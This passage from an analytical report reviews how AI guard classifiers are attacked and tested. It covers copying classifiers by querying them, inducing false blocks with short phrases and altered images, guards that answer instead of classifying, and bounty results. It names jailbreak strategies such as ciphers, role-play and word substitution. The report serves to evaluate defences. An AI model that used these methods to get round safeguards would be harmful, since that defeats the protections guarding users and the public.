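The original attack works without scores, weights or knowledge of how the developer worded the policy. The adaptive search needs scores, so it mainly threatens open guard models.

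In either case the weakness is of the first kind. Kanwat measured whether requests got past the guard, but a request that does so still has to get past the target model's own refusals. The added text may make that less likely, because the target receives it too. The guarded system becomes worse than the target alone only if someone relies on the guard's approval. For example, a developer might relax the target's refusal training because there is a guard, or let an AI agent carry out any action the guard has cleared. Kanwat advises developers never to act on the guard's verdict alone.

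### Copying a classifier's decisions

An attacker who can't download a classifier might build a copy by querying it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on each system's responses to behave the same way. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the copy.

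The 0.92 comes from multiple-choice questions about ethical values, so it doesn't measure how often the copy and the original block the same messages. In a second test that comes closer to measuring this, Yao and colleagues gave both the same attack prompts and had Llama Guard score how toxic their answers were, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

| System | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: copy | Prompt injections: original | Prompt injections: copy |
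|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT, so it lacked much of the original's safety. On prompt injections, the copies' scores were closer to the originals', and with GPT-4o as the judge, the copies were slightly safer.

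It is also unclear whether the copies reproduced the decisions of a separate classifier, because a refusal from ChatGPT can come from the model's own training instead, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. In the more successful version of the method, the researchers asked the chat system to score the copy's answers, but those scores may not match its classifiers' decisions. An experiment on a classifier whose decisions the researchers could observe directly would show how faithful such copies are.

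An attacker with a good copy of the classifier could practise in private, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their stand-in. Yao and colleagues tested whether a copy trained on one kind of attack could recognise the other, but did not use the copies to develop attacks on the originals. For now, the evidence for that step comes from the experiment with the stand-in.

They propose three countermeasures and test none of them:

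- The developer can watch for patterns of queries that look like probing.
- The system can withhold or blur its responses to suspicious queries.
- The developer can keep changing the policy, so that a copy goes out of date.

The first fits UK AISI's advice to monitor patterns across many interactions. The other two would also affect honest users, who would get vaguer refusals or find that a question allowed last week is now blocked.

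Anyone with ordinary access can copy the classifier by sending it enough queries. A copy makes the classifier easier to defeat, which again makes it a second target in the first sense. The target model's refusals can be copied in the same way, so leaving the classifier out doesn't protect a developer from copying. The classifier does add a new loss, because a copy partly reveals the developer's private policy to both competitors and attackers.

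### Making a guard block harmless text

Induced false alarms are a clearer case of the second sense. The attacker makes the guard block other people's legitimate requests rather than trying to get a forbidden answer. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) tested a version in which the attacker inserts a short piece of text into a template that the victim's software adds to every request.

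With access to Llama Guard 3's weights, Zhang and colleagues found phrases of about 30 characters that made the guard block 97% of the harmless requests they were added to, which included mathematics, programming and general questions. An attacker who can add text to a request could also get it blocked by adding something openly harmful, but blocking it would then be correct. The experiment shows that the added text can instead be short and have no obvious meaning, which makes it hard for the victim to spot. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. Averaged over the seven settings tested with full access, the attack made the original block about 76% of requests and Llama Guard 3 block 93%.

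A target model can also refuse by mistake, so the fair comparison is with a system that has no separate guard. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on chat models, and the attacker saw only the responses.

| Model | Harmless requests blocked or refused |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | 12–16% |

Putting Llama Guard 3 in front of GPT-4o would therefore make this attack much more damaging. Adding the guard would matter less for Vicuna, because an attack with access to Vicuna's weights already made it refuse 88% to nearly 100% of harmless requests without any guard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons better, but the comparison can't confirm this because GPT-4o also differs from the other models in many other ways.

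One existing defence randomly changes the text before the guard reads it, and another adds protective text. Both reduced the attack's success, but the guard then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones when there was no attack. Once someone notices that too many requests are failing, the practical remedy is to inspect the template and delete the text the attack added.

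The main limit on this attack is that the attacker needs access to the victim's requests, through either a flaw in the victim's software or a template the victim copies from an untrustworthy source. Someone who has broken into a computer can usually do worse things than cause refusals, though Zhang and colleagues point out that causing refusals is harder to notice than shutting the program down. AI agents give attackers another way to reach the requests, because they pass text from one program to another.

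Fixing a classifier so that it misses fewer attacks can also make false alarms easier to cause. After Kanwat's training, Llama Guard 3 flagged more than a fifth of harmless messages that contained an imitation of its prompt, whereas the same text had little effect before. An attacker who could insert such text into a victim's requests would get many of them blocked.

### Making a guard block harmless images

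Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made small changes to ordinary photographs so that guard models classified them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to use them, without having to break into anything. The researchers present induced false alarms as an unexplored threat, but Zhang and colleagues had studied them in text almost two years earlier.

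The attacker doesn't know what a user will ask about a picture, so Shi and colleagues tested each altered picture with ten realistic requests that they had not used when altering it. The table shows how often four guards blocked altered pictures from two public collections, at the larger of two limits on how much a picture could change.

| Guard model | TextVQA pictures | VQAv2 pictures |
|---|---|---|
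| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The guards blocked almost none of the unaltered pictures, largely because the researchers had already removed pictures and requests that caused alarms. This result is therefore weak evidence of the guards' normal false positive rates.

The attack could also make a guard report a particular category that the attacker chose, such as violent crime or sexual content. This worked in 77% to 81% of attempts on two of the guards. Account monitoring is one of the main defences against automated attacks on classifiers, but if a service suspends accounts after repeated violations, induced false alarms could get innocent users suspended.

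Simple image processing weakened the attack a little. Compressing the picture lowered the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing it lowered the rate to 61.4%. The attack had not been adapted to either step, so an attacker who expected them might do better.

The attacker needs the guard's weights, and a picture made for one guard worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. A service with a private guard is therefore much safer from this attack than one that uses a public model unchanged. The low transfer also suggests that these pictures would rarely make the target model refuse, unless it processes images in the same way as the guard. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, but if it is true, a service with an open image guard is worse off under this attack than one with no guard. Users can trigger the attack just by uploading a picture they found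 online.

### Guard models that answer the request

The last weakness is that a language model used as a classifier may answer a prompt instead of classifying it. Two guard models did this in Young's test, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%.

A program identified these cases by looking for long, conversational responses, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The test stopped every response after 128 tokens, so it couldn't show whether the guards would have written anything long and detailed. The published examples are fairly mild. In one, the guard plays a customer service agent, and in another it writes a fake news story about coffee making people immortal. These examples show that the guards abandoned their task, but they are weak evidence that a guard would give useful help with a serious crime.

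Young attributes this to the guards' origins as general assistants. Fine-tuning makes "safe" and "unsafe" the most likely first words for texts like the training examples, but the model can still produce every other word in its vocabulary. An unusual prompt can make the start of an ordinary answer more likely than either verdict. Guard models also tend to refuse less readily than chat models, because their job is to label harmful requests rather than decline them.

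A user can trigger this failure without special access. It makes the guarded system worse than the target alone only if the application shows the guard's text to the user or passes it to another model. The user may then get an answer that the target would have refused to write. Most applications need only the guard's verdict, so they have no reason to do either.

Accepting only a fixed set of verdicts contains the problem. The application can reject any output other than "safe", "unsafe" and the permitted category names. It can also avoid generating text altogether by using a probability as the score, as with Llama Guard, but counting only the two verdicts:

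**score = P("unsafe") ÷ (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))**

Kanwat scored most of the guards this way. Classifiers that produce only a number, such as activation probes, can't write an answer. A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict needs more care, because the developer has to keep the reasoning hidden too.

Restricting a guard's output to "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't make the verdict correct. Suppose a harmful prompt leads the guard to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.002 and "safe" a probability of 0.006, with the remaining 0.992 on words that would begin a reply (the numbers are invented). The score for "unsafe" is 0.002 ÷ 0.008 = 0.25, which is below a blocking threshold of 0.5, so the request gets through even though the guard would almost certainly have begun a reply instead of classifying it. The developer can catch this by also blocking messages for which the sum of the two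 probabilities is very low. However, this would also block harmless messages that produce a low sum, which gives an attacker another way to cause false alarms.

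## Human red-teaming and bug bounties

An automated search tries only the kinds of changes its designers built in, but a person who gets stuck can think of something else. Anthropic has therefore judged its constitutional classifiers mainly by how well they resist paid human attackers.

### The task and the grading

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find in its product. Participants in Anthropic's programmes receive eight or ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them, and the payment rises with the number of questions answered.

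Anthropic grades the answers with the checklists described earlier, which a language model writes based on answers from a model without safeguards. To pass, an answer needs at least half of the unguarded model's average score. For example, if the unguarded model averages 10 points on a hypothetical 12-point checklist, a participant's answer needs at least 5 points to pass.

This standard measures how much information the safeguards hold back, not how dangerous an answer is. An answer could earn five points and still lack the one step that a novice couldn't work out alone. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from help that someone could act on.

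### The first bounty programme

Anthropic ran its first programme for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, and told them how the system was built. About 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

The paper's figure of "over 3,000" hours of red-teaming is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it.

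Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The system that achieved this was an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. An improved version covering the same topics refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the chemical-weapons version discussed earlier raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The bounty participants did not attack either of these versions. Their failure is good evidence that a very strict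 classifier can resist universal jailbreaks, but a usable classifier has to let through far more text, which may include some attacks.

One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because they traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a user of the product would still have received the answers. Cunningham and colleagues later found that bugs in the surrounding software could also act as jailbreaks.

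The best genuine reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others asked for very long answers, which earned more checklist points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models even when the request is openly harmful. The classifiers seem to have stopped those jailbreaks, which are most of what an ordinary misuser is likely to try.

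### From answered questions to a finished weapon

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect these results to real harm. They treat making a weapon as a series of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, based on their most successful participant, with only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is:

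**0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%**

Under a model meant only as an illustration, the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude.

The model's result depends heavily on the independence assumption. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question in the bounty and only four on the hardest, so some steps are much better protected than others. An attacker who fails at one step can also try again, choose a different method or look for the missing information elsewhere. However, the model's 60% comes from the best of about 183 people, and most attackers would do worse.

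The payments also limit what the bounty can show. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 per estimated hour of work. Participants could earn the full reward with answers half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve an attack beyond that. An attacker with more money or a stronger motive might go further.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough.

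Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first level is also 339, so the participant count may leave out those who didn't pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the attack for some of the others. The remaining two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but neither did it with one strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

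The demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the first bounty did not, but this does not show that the prototype was stronger. If universal jailbreaks occurred at random, at an average of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would still produce none about 28% of the time. The questions and feedback also differed between the two tests.

Two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. A criminal has no grader and can test weapon instructions only by following them. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a real product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain them against new attacks. However, the test lasted only a week, and all the successes came in the last two days, after participants had had time to learn from their failures, so a second week would probably have brought more.

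The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. These errors probably didn't affect the number of winners, because Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic designed its later exchange classifier to catch these word substitutions.

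### Comparing four generations

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers test four systems, starting with their own rebuild of the older design. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Because some systems received much more testing than others, the researchers divided each count by the number of queries sent.

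| System | Target model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

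The measured rate falls by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last. The intervals in the final column, which are not in the paper, show how much of this could be luck. They treat each vulnerability as a rare random event, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. A count of 13 is then compatible with a true average of anywhere from 6.92 to 22.23, and a count of 1 with an average from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by the number of queries in thousands gives:

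**First system: 6.92 ÷ 695 ≈ 0.010 to 22.23 ÷ 695 ≈ 0.032**

**Production system: 0.025 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.0001 to 5.57 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.028**

The two ranges overlap almost completely, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the systems directly. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the production system received about 22% of the combined queries. If both were equally robust, the production system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The counts therefore don't establish that the production system is harder to break than the first.

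The same applies to the exchange classifier. Its rate was less than half that of the older design, but if the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 25% of the time. The exchange classifier and the cascade had nearly identical rates, but both rates are too uncertain to show that the cascade, which uses less compute, is as robust.

Pooling the results from the three newer systems, which all judge the answer together with the request, gives somewhat better evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but this grouping was chosen after the results were known. The calculation also assumes that vulnerabilities are independent, so the uncertainty is larger if one person found several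 variants of the same trick.

### Changes between the tests

The programmes also changed in ways that could have raised or lowered the rates. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions, with their checklists, to practise on. They say this practice improved the submissions, and it should also have made vulnerabilities easier to find.

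They also replaced participants' limited credit with free access. This may encourage people to send more queries, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query without making the system more robust. The researchers counted only queries from people whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude those using the free access for ordinary work.

The maximum bounty also rose to $35,000, with larger rewards for universal attacks and smaller ones for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. An attacker whose strategy worked on six questions might now keep improving it or not bother to report it.

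The target models also differed, though Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much for the first two systems. The production system's probe reads the target model's activations, so its result is harder to separate from the model it guards. The newer systems didn't achieve their lower rates just by being stricter, since they refused less real traffic than the rebuilt older system.

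### What counts as universal

Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the rebuilt older system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of the unguarded model. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier and none for the cascade or the production system.

Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody succeeds therefore can't show that no universal jailbreak exists, and the production system's count of zero comes from a programme of the same kind. UK AISI's automated attack, described earlier, also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers well enough to qualify as a universal jailbreak.

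The counts of zero universal jailbreaks also depend on the definition. In their introduction, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production system fits that description, since it yielded answers to at least six of eight questions. They report no universal jailbreak because they required answers to all eight. The stricter test is defensible, since a missing answer could stop a novice, but an attacker with six detailed answers has still obtained a lot of information.

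### Hours of work

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and its finder took 30 hours to discover it. Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But this minimum comes from a single discovery, and the fastest of 13 discoveries is likely to be quicker than a single one even if the average time is the same. The researchers acknowledge that the measure depends strongly on how much testing a system received.

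Average times have a related problem, because they include only people who succeeded. The four universal jailbreaks for the older system took 27 hours on average, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. These times are self-reported, and the second is a single case. For the production system, the successful attacker spent 30 hours, which indicates what a talented person needs when things go well. A typical attacker would probably need much longer and might never succeed. The 1,736 hours reported for that system are the total for all participants over the whole campaign, including any work done after the attack was found.

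### How much a jailbreak damages the answer

The two disguises mentioned at the start made Claude Opus 4 less accurate on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions that Cunningham and colleagues used. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the losses are larger than they first appear when compared with the model's accuracy above that level.

| Format | Accuracy of Claude Opus 4 | Points above guessing |
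|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 74.2% | 49.2 |
| One evasive format | 49% | 24.0 |
| The other evasive format | 32.3% | 7.3 |

Claude lost about half of its advantage over guessing in one format and about 85% in the other. For novices who can't tell which answers are wrong, this could hinder them as much as a refusal. The checklist grading may understate the loss, because an answer can mention the right topics and still get important details wrong.

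However, the loss comes from these particular disguises, and other jailbreaks can get past a classifier with little loss. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. OpenAI measured almost no loss from the best universal jailbreak that its automated red-teaming found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Stopping the attack therefore depended on the safeguards, which initially cut its success to 10.0% and, after OpenAI added further countermeasures, to 0%.

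### Tests by government experts

Anthropic designed and ran the programmes described so far. UK AISI's tests are more independent, although the institute works with the companies and often receives more access than the public has.

In these tests, AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The 40-fold increase mentioned at the start comes from two tests on biological misuse, six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system and more than seven hours to break the second. Davies (2025) gave further comparisons from the institute's work in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and called time "a pretty rough metric".

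| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The 40-fold figure partly compares two different activities. In the 10-minute case, the experts looked up a publicly known attack and applied it, so the time excludes the work of inventing it. In the seven-hour case, they had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the second system might also take 10 minutes to break. The increase still shows that the second system withstood the attacks already in circulation, which is useful against people who can only copy. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours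 to develop a similar attack.

The comparison within one model is better evidence of where the protection comes from, because the model's general ability is the same for both kinds of request. The 30-fold difference must therefore come from something specific to biology. Davies attributes it to targeted investment by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed, but they suggest that a classifier trained on one topic leaves other topics about as exposed as before.

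### Independent results in 2026

The time experts need to find a jailbreak has not clearly kept rising. When UK AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

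In several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

These times are not good evidence of a decline from the seven hours in 2025, because the earlier test was about biology, where few legitimate users need the most dangerous details. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, so a classifier can't be as strict. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, see the exact wording of the policy and watch the classifiers' verdicts in real time, none of which a criminal could do. But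 Davies notes that attackers' methods improve along with the defences, so an hour of expert work in 2026 may achieve more than an hour did in 2024.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month with similar access. OpenAI says it addressed all of their findings before launch. Many weaknesses may still have remained, because blocking a known attack may do little to stop the next one. UK AISI succeeded again after each round of fixes.

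In biology tests of GPT-5.5, expert red-teamers got past the model's own refusals after sustained effort, but OpenAI reports that its safety reasoning classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The final version of the system blocked all the severe jailbreaks that testers had found and verified. This is OpenAI's own account and doesn't include the number of attempts or hours, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would miss a jailbreak.

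The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank both for this work but don't report its results separately. OpenAI describes a CAISI assessment of GPT-5.5's hacking skills, but that assessment measured what the model can do, partly using a version that refused fewer requests, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards resist attacks.

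## Classifiers in deployed systems

Live use shows how often a classifier interrupts ordinary users and how quickly its developer can fix it. It provides much less information about missed attacks, because nobody labels all the traffic the classifier lets through.

### How often the classifiers fire

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran its production system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live messages without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and that the whole system flagged 0.05%. The larger classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

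Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's first system, and also give rates for three other systems.

| System | Production traffic refused | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| First published system (2025) | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Anthropic's rebuilt version of that design | 0.073% | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
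| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

Anthropic's announcement describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The starting figure was not statistically significant, and it comes from a different target model and a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. The rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, so about 0.31 of the 0.33 percentage point drop came before Anthropic added exchange classifiers, cascades or probes. The comparison supports the claim that Anthropic's classifiers now interrupt far fewer people than the first published system would have, but it doesn't show that the new architecture is the reason.

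The production system refused about a third fewer queries than the rebuilt version, but 30% to 40% more than the two intermediate systems. Its advantage over those two is that it uses much less compute. Its refusal rate is also only 120 to 140 queries per million higher than theirs, and a slightly different threshold could reverse the order.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is a share of all production queries. Some of the flagged queries were probably real attempts at misuse, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is at most 0.05%.

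These low rates also depend on a narrow policy about weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, with classifiers that covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, they fired in less than 5% of sessions. That looks a hundred times worse than 0.05%, but a session can contain many queries. If a session has 20 queries (an invented figure) and flags are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect:

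**1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 1% of sessions**

On that assumption, Fable 5's classifiers fired up to about five times as often as the earlier system.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also runs a classifier that uses little compute before one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues describe the biology monitor from OpenAI's 2025 system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with a model). Its first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology. Texts about biology then go to the second classifier. Anthropic's first stage screened for jailbreak attempts instead.

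A topic filter has an easier task and doesn't need to be trained on jailbreaks. If a new jailbreak leaves the subject of the request visible, the text still reaches the second tier. But a disguise that hides the subject, such as replacing the names of pathogens with harmless words, could defeat the whole monitor, because the filter sends only text that looks like biology to the second tier. The filter also sends ordinary biology homework there, and because the second tier uses more compute, this is practical only if biology makes up a small share of traffic.

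By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, had described one of the company's systems in similar terms, with a first-stage probe that escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity.

### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, and relaxes some of the safeguards on biology or hacking for them.

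Separate classifiers make it easy to lift safeguards for selected users one topic at a time. When it launched the previous pair of models, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. If those limits were trained into the model, each combination would need its own set of weights. As of 6 October 2026, Anthropic has since divided its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access.

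The classifiers account for nearly all of the measured difference between the two products on hacking tasks. They fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of the Firefox browser with known flaws. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, produced one in 131 attempts.

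Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That is true of requests the classifiers catch. An attacker who gets past them reaches the same model as a Mythos customer, and the only remaining safeguards are the model's refusal training and Anthropic's later monitoring.

The refusal training has not become correspondingly stronger. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the production safeguards, the new model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5. Most of the gap between the new model and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, which Anthropic graded conservatively, so the gap is weak evidence about how the model handles requests involving weapons or hacking. But Anthropic also found the model somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to believe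 users who claimed to have authorisation, which matters more for hacking.

Vetting customers is the other part of the difference, and it supplies information that a classifier lacks. In its published policy for Fable 5, Anthropic divides requests related to cybersecurity into four groups:

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
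| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk requests differ from criminal ones in who is doing the work and under what authority, and that a classifier can't reliably detect either from the text. The company therefore blocks both kinds of request for general users, but lets some verified professionals apply for an exemption.

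### What happens when a classifier fires

In Claude's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 or 5.1 normally goes to a weaker model instead of ending in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 answers questions about biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 answers those about hacking. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the Opus model until they switch back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation. On the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, a block stops the response unless the customer has set up a fallback.

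The fallback means a false alarm does less harm. A student with a harmless question about viruses still gets an answer from a good model, so Anthropic can use a classifier that flags questions much more readily. The fallback doesn't help professionals who need the stronger model. Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5.1 for professional biology research, because the classifiers flag a large fraction of questions about drug design and toxicology.

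An attacker who sees a visible notice learns exactly which part of the system stopped him, and McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide this information. But users have strong reasons to want a notice. Anthropic initially planned hidden safeguards that would have made Fable 5's answers less useful when it was used to develop competing frontier models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped this plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. In a revised system card, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguards with a fallback to an Opus model.

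The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected accounts, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Someone who planted suspicious text on a web page might be able to get conversations switched to a weaker model when the model reads that page. This is a milder form of the induced false alarms described earlier.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. Automated searches such as UK AISI's can need hundreds of thousands of attempts, so charging for each block makes them more expensive. Honest users also pay when a classifier wrongly blocks their requests, so Anthropic charges only in the categories with the fewest false alarms, which do not include hacking.

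### Updates to Fable 5's classifiers

Fable 5's first three months gave Anthropic several occasions to update its classifiers.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

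Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier 18 days after the order. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed that blocking one known technique may not stop the next.

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier after launch. The classifier initially blocked almost all biology questions, because the company preferred an overly broad classifier to a delayed release. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own testing. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but gives no figures. The update clearly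 helped ordinary users, but its effect on determined attackers is unknown.

When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the biology safeguards and changed the cybersecurity ones. The new cybersecurity safeguards let users look for flaws in source code and block much less defensive coding than the old ones did. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need these searches because they often lack the source code.

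Anthropic also reports testing this update's robustness by giving an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the guarded system and telling it whenever a classifier blocked something. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Of the three updates, this one provides the best evidence that a developer can reduce false alarms without making attacks easier. However, the target model also changed, so the test doesn't isolate the classifier's effect. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself.

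### A guard model that its maker retrains for each new threat

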